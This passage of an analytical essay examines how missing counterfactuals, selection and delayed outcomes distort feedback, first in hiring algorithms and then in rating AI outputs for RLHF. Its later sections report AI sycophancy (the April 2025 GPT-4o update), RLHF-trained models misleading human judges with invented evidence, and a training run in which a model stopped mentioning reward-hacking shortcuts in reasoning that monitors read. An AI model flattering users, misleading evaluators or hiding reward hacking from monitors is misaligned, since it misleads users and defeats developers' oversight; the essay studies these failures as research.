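| 400 of 2,900 | 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16 | 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14 |

At first the bonus leads the algorithm to prefer the unusual applicants despite their poor forecast. Once it has seen enough of them do no better than forecast, it stops preferring them. If they had done better, their predicted chance would have risen and they would have kept their place without the bonus. The bonus directly opposes the hot stove effect, because it is larger for a university from which an employer has hired only three people than for one from which it has hired a hundred.

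### Judging people the company never interviewed

Li and colleagues had records of 88,666 applications from 2016 to early 2019. They trained both algorithms on the first two years and used them to select from the 39,947 applications that followed. The company had rejected about 95% of applicants without an interview, so most of the applicants the algorithms selected had no outcome. The researchers dealt with this in several ways, each with a different weakness.

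The simplest method was to look only at people the company did interview. When the ordinary algorithm and a model of the recruiters' preferences each selected the half of this group it rated highest, the company had hired about 17% of the people selected only by the algorithm and 7% of those selected only by the recruiter model. The exploring algorithm did about as well against the recruiter model. But recruiters might already have screened out the hopeless applicants before the interviews. Their preferences could then seem useless for choosing among interviewees, for the same reason that height seems unimportant among professional basketball players.

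To cover everyone, they reweighted the interviewed applicants to stand in for similar people without interviews. This works only if the data include everything important that recruiters saw. That assumption is more believable here than in most places because the recruiters worked from standardised online forms. Every type of applicant the algorithms chose also had some chance of an interview under the old system. However, all the estimates depend on only about 200 people the company hired in the later period.

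| Who picks the interviewees | Share the company would hire | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Lastly, they used differences in how strict the screeners were. Among applicants who got an interview only because a lenient screener happened to read their form, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. This supports the reweighted estimates without assuming that the forms contained everything relevant, although it covers only borderline applicants.

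Both algorithms seem to have been much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The evidence for exploration itself is weaker. Over 16 months, the exploring algorithm's estimated success rate was five percentage points below the ordinary one's. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because it tried weaker candidates early on. In theory, what it learned should lead to better choices in the long run, but their data do not show this. The data do show that the company could have explored widely and still done far better than it did.

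Nobody ran the company's hiring this way, either. The algorithms could learn only from people they selected whom recruiters had also interviewed. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that selects 50 theatre graduates when the company had interviewed only five. If those five were typical, the algorithm learns slowly, but if recruiters had somehow picked the best five, it will overestimate theatre graduates and keep selecting them.

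The largest reservation is that the main outcome was whether the company hired the person, not whether the person was good at the job. An algorithm could score well by learning the preferences of later interviewers. The algorithms' scores also seemed to match performance ratings and promotions better than the recruiters' preferences did, but these data covered only a small number of hires, and Li and colleagues call the evidence noisy. They avoided an error they describe as common among other screening algorithms, which is to record everyone the company never interviewed as someone it would not have hired. An algorithm built this way counts every rejection as correct.

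### Whether people use what they learn

Recovered outcomes are useful only if they change somebody's mind. Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, tested whether feedback does this on 900 people with at least two years' hiring experience. Each made 20 choices between two fictional candidates, using scores for mental ability, conscientiousness and an unstructured interview. They also had a formula that weighted these scores 50%, 40% and 10%, with most of the arithmetic already done.

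After each choice, some participants learned how far off their own forecasts were, some learned how far off the formula's were, some learned both and some learned neither. The feedback covered both candidates, including the one the participant had turned down. Real employers almost never get feedback this complete or this quick, yet it did not change how often participants' choices agreed with the formula's. Participants who were told nothing about their own accuracy moved slightly further from the formula's forecasts over time, but the effect was close to zero.

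This may be partly because 20 noisy results are not very persuasive. In the sample feedback that Thiele and colleagues print, the participant misses by 6 points on one candidate and 47 on the other, while the formula misses by 6.9 and 22.1. The formula is much better overall, but anyone who wants to believe in their own judgment can remember the first candidate. A summary over several hundred hires might have worked better. The participants were also playing an online game, with no real employee to deal with afterwards.

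Interviews make matters worse, because they add confidence without adding accuracy. Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016), in *Overconfidence in personnel selection*, gave people responsible for hiring either test scores alone or test scores plus the results of unstructured interviews. Those who saw the interview results were more overconfident. They also chose worse, according to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, which explains that the candidates were based on real airline employees, so the researchers could check the choices against job performance. Overconfidence is the gap between how sure people are and how often they are right, so it can grow just because accuracy falls. But Kausel and colleagues also report an experiment in which students bet on their forecasts, and there overconfidence was costly in itself, as the more overconfident students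 won less.

Dana and colleagues asked 76 students to predict other students' grades for a semester. The participants knew the earlier grades of everyone they judged. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.31 after a 20-minute interview, and at 0.61 when they had not met the person. Using the interviewee's earlier grade average as the prediction would have given a correlation of 0.65.

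For some participants, the interviewee secretly began answering halfway through by a rule based on the letters in the question, which made the answers effectively random. Participants rated these interviews at least as informative as the honest ones. An interviewer can make a coherent story out of almost any set of answers and feel that they have learned something. However, the experiment used only five interviewees, and in a follow-up where students watched interviews instead of conducting them, the interviews did no detectable harm to the predictions. The evidence that interviews make people feel informed therefore seems stronger than the evidence that they make predictions worse.

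### Who pays for the answer

Most organisations would rather not run these tests because the loss is immediate and the benefit uncertain, which is also why the waiter hesitates to give good service to customers he thinks are stingy. In the example with 100 random hires, the employer gives up about 16 successes. If it then finds a way of choosing that raises its success rate by five percentage points, it gains 10 successes a year on 200 places and recovers the loss within two years. It might also discover that it can stop paying staff to conduct interviews. But if the test shows that the old method was fine, the employer gains only a better reason to be confident in it.

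The loss also looks bigger than it is. Of 20 people hired at random, about nine would fail, but about six of the 20 people they replaced would have failed too. People will overlook those six because they will be thinking of the nine failures the firm had originally rejected. Albanese and colleagues write that one or two students with low marks who run into serious trouble are enough to turn a medical faculty against a new admissions policy. They recommend keeping records for the whole group, so that the faculty can compare two bad cases with 30 or 40 good ones.

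A more serious objection is that the applicants take a risk too. A student who fails after two years of medical school has lost the time and probably the fees, and someone who leaves a steady job for one they cannot do may be worse off than if the employer had rejected them. Adults can decide whether to take that risk, but only if they know about it, and telling them that they got in by lottery may affect how they perform. Extra support would protect them but make the results harder to interpret.

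An institution can reduce the risk by holding its lottery only among people who meet a minimum standard. The University of Wisconsin's medical school used 12 years of its own records to find the point above which higher marks and test scores no longer improved students' chances of graduating and passing their licensing exams. Choosing at random above such a line should put few people in danger. But the records cover only students the school admitted, and those with low marks probably had other strengths, so the line may be too low for applicants in general. The school would also learn nothing new about people below the line.

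Random acceptance is much harder to defend where failure hurts other people. Few would want a court to release defendants by lottery to improve its data. In such cases, the differences between lenient and strict judges may be the best evidence available, since they come from decisions the judges were making anyway.

An applicant who ranked 190th may also complain of losing a place to someone drawn from the rejected pile. The complaint is strong only if the ranking predicts performance, which is what the employer is running the test to find out. An uncertainty bonus raises a similar difficulty, since it favours people for being unfamiliar rather than for being good. Li and colleagues found that even when the exploring algorithm could not see race, ethnicity or sex, it chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did, which may matter to employers who worry about legal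 challenges to quotas. Chance already played a part at the company they studied, where whether a borderline applicant got an interview depended on which screener opened the file.

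## What feedback raters of AI outputs receive

People who rate the answers of AI systems can rarely check their judgment the way an employer can by hiring a rejected applicant and seeing how that person performs. Companies pay for these ratings and use them to train the systems, so a mistake that raters learn to make can affect everyone who uses the systems.

### How ratings train an AI system

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI's contractors rate ChatGPT's answers. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. A written guide tells contractors to look for answers that are helpful, accurate, clear and suitably warm.

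People can't rate every answer a system will give, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the AI system until its answers get high scores from the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), RLHF is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer even when nobody can write a formula for one. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on the ratings.

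Many reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, adapt it to allow for careless raters. If two answers deserve scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*θ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Here *θ* measures the rater's commitment, from 0 to 1. When one answer deserves one point more than another, a fully committed rater prefers it about 73% of the time, while a rater with a *θ* of 0 chooses at random. The standard version assumes that *θ* is 1 for everyone. The developer sees only the choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most likely. The formula doesn't include what happened when somebody used an answer.

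When people rate AI outputs, feedback can mislead the raters, the reward model and the developer. Raters learn which choices count as correct from checks on their work. The reward model learns from the ratings which answers people prefer. If the developer tests it on more ratings from the same people, it will pass even if it repeats their mistakes. The developer judges whether the AI system is improving by scores from the reward model or from tests with an answer key.

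### What tells a rater that a rating was right

Companies often check raters by mixing in test items, or "golden questions", whose answers the company already knows. Liu and colleagues propose paying raters a bonus if they do well enough on these items. They recommend choosing items with highly certain answers and the same format as ordinary work. Certain answers make the test fair, but probably also make it easier than the rest of the job. A rater who passes learns that they can judge clear cases, but may learn little about how well they judge difficult ones. Hogarth and colleagues call this case C, where the learning setting is only part of the target setting.

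Raters also can't learn from a bonus which items they got wrong. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, describes fuller feedback. Before starting work, raters went through a calibration phase with individual reports and group discussions of their errors. Only those who agreed with experts' ratings often enough could continue.

Companies also compare raters with each other. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) gives the rationale that someone who often agrees with others is probably accurate, while someone who often disagrees may be confused or unreliable. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of ratings, up to five people rated each answer, and the developers kept the three ratings that agreed most. The company that supplied the raters removed people who consistently disagreed with the others. The final dataset excludes about half of all the ratings.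 For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the developers also discarded pairs of answers on which even the three closest ratings differed widely.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who wrote in 2022 that they had not filtered raters by agreement, though they had banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that a large and varied set of ratings would be as good an investment as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

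Some raters also have their work reviewed. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors lose their jobs if reviewers catch them using AI to write their ratings. One document tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This makes sense for catching cheats, but an honest rater who comes under suspicion won't know what to change. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Test items and agreement checks are well suited to catching such a rater.

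Raters often don't know what standard they have to meet. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, only 14% said the measures used to judge them were completely clear. One worker asked how people could improve if nobody told them why their work had been rejected. Another, an expert in business, described being marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. Managers often answered appeals by suggesting that workers raise their average by doing more tasks. The survey comes from a trade union and covers several kinds of data work, so its findings may not be typical of people who rate chatbots.

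Better feedback seems to help. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year as they wrote conversations for testing AI systems. One group dealt directly with the researchers, while the other heard from them only through an intermediary. The first group wrote better conversations, though fewer and less varied ones. But the first group was paid by the hour and the second by the task, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

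### Raters rarely learn what an answer led to

Raters don't learn from any of these checks whether an answer helped the person who asked for it. There seem to be no figures on how often they find out, but the way they work makes it unlikely. OpenAI's contractors don't see usernames, and their task ends when they have rated and critiqued the answers. The user may never have seen some of those answers, and nobody can observe whether an unseen answer would have helped, just as an employer can't observe how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

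The company also can't easily judge a rater by how well the finished system performs because, as Liu and colleagues point out, developers mix ratings with training data from many other sources.

A person who rates advice before its consequences are known is partly predicting them. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes between the benefit a person expects from an answer and the benefit they actually get. It proposes simulating the answer's consequences and showing them to people before they rate it. Its theoretical analysis finds that hindsight generally makes the trained system more useful to people. But a simulated outcome can also be wrong, and the rater would have no easy way to tell.

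Developers can use real outcomes as feedback when the task is to predict public events. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model to forecast events that have already happened, while hiding any information from after the forecast date. The reward depends on what happened, so nobody has to judge whether the forecast sounded sensible, and developers don't have to wait for the outcome. Like Hogarth's weather forecasters, the model gets a result whatever it predicted. But most questions people ask a chatbot have no public result to check.

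### An accurate rater who fails the checks

Agreement and test items teach raters to match a standard. This is sound feedback only if the standard is right.

Suppose five people each compare 100 pairs of answers to tax questions. In 80 pairs, the better answer is obvious and everyone chooses it. In the other 20, the answer that reads better contains an error that four of the raters miss. The fifth, a former accountant, notices the error every time and chooses the other answer.

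| | Agrees with the majority | Chooses the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four other raters | 100% | 80% |
| The accountant | 80% | 100% |

An accountant may be the only accurate rater of AI answers about accounting if the other raters share a misconception. If the company requires 85% agreement with the other raters, it will dismiss the accountant. Test items will not prevent this if whoever wrote them shares the misconception. To keep the job, the accountant has to learn to choose answers that they know are wrong.

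The reward model learns the same error. With all five raters, the wrong answers get 80% of the votes in those 20 pairs, so under the standard formula they score about 1.4 points higher than the right ones. Without the accountant, the wrong answers get every vote, and the best fit to the data makes the gap as large as possible. A reward model that predicted the other four raters perfectly would still score the wrong answer higher in a fifth of the pairs. The developer would see that the raters agree and that the reward model predicts their choices, and might conclude that dismissing the accountant had improved the data.

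Agreement is much better evidence when raters make unrelated mistakes. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. With 25 such raters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. In the tax example, hiring 20 more people who don't know about the error still leaves the majority right 80% of the time, because more data removes only random error, as with the employer's growing sample of hires.

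Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers for *Data Annotation as Measurement*. They argue that raters can agree because they all misinterpret a concept or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Comparing every rating with the true answer would reveal this, but companies need raters because they don't have all the true answers.

Raters are more likely to share gaps in knowledge when they rate answers outside their expertise. The Communications Workers of America says that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

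On some questions, a rating is right simply because it matches the standard. DeepMind once asked raters to look for violations of rules such as one against giving financial advice. A rater who flags such advice is correct because the rule forbids it, even if the advice would have helped users. Where people's values differ, there may be no single right answer that the majority could get wrong. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset, not counting pairs where nobody felt strongly.

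Deciding whose ratings to keep can change the standard. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters doesn't always matter this much. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a different team excluded one of 47 raters, and restoring that person's 14 reviews moved the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

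### When the answer key is wrong

Expert answer keys also contain errors. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and gave them to AI systems. The problems required numerical answers so that another AI model would not have to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

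At first, Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had written those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected them, Astra's answer proved to be right in every case. Before the correction, a rater who preferred Astra's answer would have lost marks for a correct choice.

Astra's disagreement with the key exposed these errors. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to check it. Matching mistakes are unlikely with numbers this hard to guess. They are more likely with ratings, where there may be only two possible answers and raters and test writers may share misconceptions.

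Errors in the key also matter more as the people or systems taking the test improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A system that answers 60% of questions correctly will lose 430 marks, about 12% of them (50) on questions where the key is wrong. A system that is right 98% of the time will lose about 70 marks, 50 of them on those same questions. A perfect system would score 95%, which is lower than the score of an otherwise perfect system that repeated all the key's mistakes.

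Some physics tests seem to have given misleading feedback on AI answers. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists rechecked answers that tests had marked wrong. They examined 152 cases from three tests drawn from public sources and blamed the AI model for only four. The others came from faulty questions, answer keys or grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key listed the equivalent √6*P*/18. These cases don't show that most answer keys are wrong, since the physicists looked only at questions that a strong model had failed on every attempt, and such questions are more likely to be faulty or have faulty keys.

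A developer who reads only the scores can draw the wrong lesson. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% on the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. After physicists reviewed the questions, it scored 79% on 116 of them. A developer who trusted the first score might have spent months trying to fix an apparent weakness in physics that was mostly caused by flaws in the test.

Answer keys produced by computer programs can be wrong too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of 300 tax problems with answers generated by a program that left out an instruction not to let one line fall below zero. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the answers. Careful test makers keep correcting their work. The research group Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in its FrontierMath tests in June 2026 and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

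### Code, proofs and other work that a computer can check

Raters can often get much better feedback in programming and mathematics. A programmer can run code on test cases and see within seconds whether it gives the right results. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, lets a computer check every step. These checks don't depend on how convincing or popular an answer is, so a rater who preferred a persuasive but broken program can discover the mistake immediately by running it. Developers can also train AI systems directly on the results of such checks.

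For these tasks, raters and AI systems work in something close to a kind environment, provided that the checks cover what matters. Suppose a program meant to identify leap years only checks whether the year is divisible by four. It will pass tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but wrongly call 2100 a leap year. The tests also don't show whether another programmer could understand the code, or whether the user wanted to know about leap years.

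Lean is stricter because it checks the whole proof, but it can't check whether the statement being proved matches the intended problem. If it doesn't match, a valid proof can settle the wrong question. Epoch AI describes a collection of 68 unsolved problems written in Lean, 18 of which it had AI translate from ordinary mathematics. It says the translations have passed an initial review but may still contain errors.

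Checking only the final result is weaker still. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of AI in theoretical physics, notes that code that runs, or numbers that match, cannot by themselves show that an argument is valid. The grading used by Chandra and colleagues would also have accepted a right number that came from bad reasoning. They add that today's systems don't seem to share physicists' sense of which problems are interesting. No answer key in their test measures that sense. Automatic checks therefore leave people to judge the qualities that are hardest to define, which are also the ones on which raters receive the weakest feedback.

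### Users who see results but rarely report them

Ordinary users can sometimes find out whether an answer worked, which paid raters can't. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap can see whether the tap still leaks. But most users don't tell the company. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat assistant for software developers over nine weeks. They could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every answer, but did so for only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

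Users also reveal their opinions in what they type next, though they rarely express approval. In the conversations studied in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback, because satisfied users often just leave. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive feedback was rare, while negative feedback was common later in conversations.

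Suppose a system gives 800 good answers and 200 bad ones. If users praise 1% of the good answers and complain about 10% of the bad ones, the company receives eight compliments and 20 complaints. About 71% of the feedback is negative, although only 20% of the answers were bad. Treating silence as satisfaction would produce the opposite error, because it would count the other 180 bad answers as good. Some of the users who received them may have given up, and others may not yet know that the answer was wrong.

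Users can also give a thumbs-up too early. A user who clicks it after reading a clear explanation of how to fix a tap has rated the explanation, much as a paid rater would. If the tap bursts a week later, the company would learn of it only if the user returned to the conversation and changed the rating. Even then, a paid rater who had given a similar answer the top score would probably never hear about it.

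## Which distortions affect the rating of AI outputs

A rater who never hears about the burst tap keeps rating as before. Other distortions can do more damage because they produce evidence that seems to confirm a mistake, as the waiter's tips did. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each distortion affects the rater, the reward model and the developer on questions whose answers a computer can't check, such as requests for advice.

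| Distortion | Rater | Reward model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing counterfactuals | Fully | Partly | Partly |
| Selection | Partly | Fully | Partly |
| Self-fulfilling judgment | Hardly at all | Partly | Fully |
| Masked errors | Fully | Fully | Partly |
| Delay | Fully | Fully | Partly |

Most of these distortions affect developers less than raters, because developers can run tests that raters can't. The exception is self-fulfilling judgment, since developers are the ones who decide to treat rising ratings as progress.

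### Consequences that nobody sees

Raters read the answers they reject as well as the ones they prefer, and the reward model is trained on the comparison. The data therefore covers rejected answers, whereas a lender's repayment records leave out the applicants it turned down. But raters rarely learn how either answer worked out, so they get less feedback on outcomes than an employer, who at least sees how the people it hired perform.

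People who use AI for their own work see the results only of what they actually did. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how well such people can judge what AI did for them. The researchers, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI.

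The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result were even further off, with both groups expecting the tasks to take nearly 40% less time.

The programmers had recorded how long each task took, but they couldn't know how long the same task would have taken the other way, with AI or without it. On these averages, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes without it, but somebody who thinks AI saved 20% must believe it would have taken about 149 minutes. Users who give an assistant a thumbs-up for saving them an afternoon may also be overestimating how long the work would have taken without it.

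The slowdown is out of date because it concerns tools from the first half of 2025. But however good a tool is, it's hard to judge how much time it saves without seeing how long the task would have taken otherwise.

Raters can judge only the answers the system wrote. If every answer to a question about back pain recommends rest, raters can pick the clearest one, but their ratings won't show how they would have judged an answer that recommended exercise. Any score the reward model gives such an answer is therefore a guess, much like a lending model's prediction about a type of borrower the lender has never accepted.

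Developers can fill this gap much more easily than employers can. They can have a person or another AI system write the missing answer and add it to the pairs that raters compare, without any patient having to follow the advice. They can also compare two versions of a system fairly by assigning users to them at random. But they usually compare the two groups using data that is easy to collect, and much of that data is more ratings.

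### Outputs and opinions that select themselves

Training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common, so raters see fewer and fewer of the kinds that earlier raters disliked. Suppose a system asks a clarifying question in 20% of its replies and answers directly in the rest. If the developer draws two replies to each of 1,000 prompts, about 320 pairs will contain one of each. If raters slightly prefer the direct answers and training cuts the share of clarifying questions to 1%, only about 20 of the next 1,000 pairs will contain one of each.

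The typical chance error in the raters' measured preference is about 3 percentage points with 320 comparisons and about 11 with 20. If the first raters were mistaken, or if users now ask vaguer questions, either problem is hard to detect from so few new ratings. This is the hot stove effect again, here in a reward model.

Selection also changes the mistakes that raters see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students checking AI-written programs often looked first for a few familiar kinds of error. After the system was trained with a reward that imitated human checks, its wrong programs contained fewer of those errors. A rater who has learned to spot an early system's mistakes may therefore look for the wrong ones in a later system. This affects raters only partly, because they can still read each new answer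 in full, but a reward model has only the ratings it was trained on.

Ratings that users volunteer come from a small, unrepresentative minority, as a figure of 0.6% in one study of a programming assistant suggests. Even a careful experiment can have an unrepresentative sample. In August 2025, METR (2026) began collecting data for a follow-up to the programmers' trial, with ten of the original participants and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both margins of error included zero.

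METR considers these figures unreliable because the study was missing some programmers and tasks. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will measure a saving of only 12.5%. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged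 more people from taking part.

Surveys are easier to run, but they may attract the enthusiasts whom the experiment lost. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower figures, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason may be that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of data that isn't important to the project.

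Seven respondents gave a figure of at least ten times on two or more questions about value. METR could see public results of two of these respondents' work and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial and had corrected for people's tendency to exaggerate. METR also suggests that they may have corrected too much or may do different work.

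### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

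An OpenAI update added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, with a small number of users. The results looked good. But such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also trained the model to improve, so the test partly checked only whether that training had worked. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

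Even if every user rates honestly, ratings can lead a developer to favor the less helpful answers. Suppose candid answers help the user 60% of the time and flattering ones 50%, but users give a thumbs-up to 10% of the candid answers and 15% of the flattering ones.

| Share of answers that flatter | Answers with a thumbs-up | Answers that help |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 51% |

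Ratings have risen by about a sixth, but the system has become less helpful. If the higher ratings lead the developer to train on them more heavily, the next version will flatter more, and its ratings will seem to justify the decision.

Unlike the waiter's good service, which really did produce better tips, a high rating can't make a wrong answer right. Raters are therefore hardly exposed to self-fulfilling judgment when they assess a single answer. The reward model is partly exposed, since its scores change the answers it scores next, as Perdomo and colleagues describe, but don't directly change what raters want. The developer is fully exposed if rising ratings are the only evidence that the system is improving, because earlier ratings helped produce the answers that are now rated highly.

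The episode is good evidence that feedback can mislead a developer in this way, but weaker evidence about the role of user ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's early view was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and start treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good.

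### Errors that become harder to see

In April 2025, users noticed within days that something was wrong. A system that makes its mistakes less noticeable would be harder to catch. Suppose 20% of a system's answers are wrong both before and after training, but training turns clumsy answers into polished ones. Raters catch 80% of the errors in clumsy answers and 40% of those in polished ones, and never reject a correct answer. The share of answers they approve would then rise from 84% to 92%, although the system is no more accurate.

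| Out of 1,000 answers | Clumsy | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that raters catch | 160 | 80 |
| Errors that raters miss | 40 | 120 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 5% | 13% |

The visible error rate halves from 16% to 8%, so the developer will think the system has become twice as reliable. But an answer that a rater has approved is now almost three times as likely to be wrong. Even a real improvement can leave users worse off if they rely on that approval. Unless the true error rate falls from 20% to below 7%, raters will miss more errors in polished answers than they did in clumsy ones.

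When polish hides a mistake in an AI output, the user is still left with a wrong answer. This differs from a training programme that hides mistakes in selection by helping badly chosen recruits succeed.

Wen and colleagues found this pattern with human judges. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of such work had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by the model worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

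Training barely increased the share of answers that were correct, but it increased the share that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward. Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. With a different reward, based on the preferences of visitors to a public chatbot site, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. On the programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%.

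People made more mistakes judging the models' answers after the models were trained. The trained models were better at arguing consistently for a wrong answer and at inventing evidence that sounded relevant. Some of their wrong programs were harder to read and passed every test that the students wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the extra mistakes, because people earned more for correct judgments and spent at least as long on the trained models' answers. The mistakes weren't limited to a few gullible people either, since at least 71% of the participants made more of them after the models were trained in every version of the experiment.

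When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, the share of correct answers rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding what looks right caused the problem. The models are now very old, and the passages were too long to read properly in three minutes, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's raters are fooled. Developers can also give experts unlimited time, so masked errors affect developers only partly. But Wen and colleagues point out that developers who glance at a few examples can be fooled too.

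A newer example involves no human raters. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, according to the report as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

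The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

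In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the pressure made the model in the other run stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Similarly, if developers train a system to avoid mistakes that raters object to, it may stop making them or make them where raters don't look.

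### Ratings that come too early

When outcomes are delayed, people rely on early substitutes, such as ratings of advice that nobody has yet followed. *RLHS* directly compares ratings given before and after the outcome. The researchers trained chatbots to advise people who were shopping, choosing a restaurant or picking an online course. Some versions learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and others from ratings given after the rater had seen a simulation of what happened next. The raters used in training were AI models, which made the experiment cheap to run, but people might have rated the conversations differently.

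As the chatbots learned from immediate ratings, their ratings rose but they became less useful. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when neither did.

The researchers then tested shopping chatbots of both kinds on 200 people recruited online. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether anything they had bought met the requirement. The benefit score in the table is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

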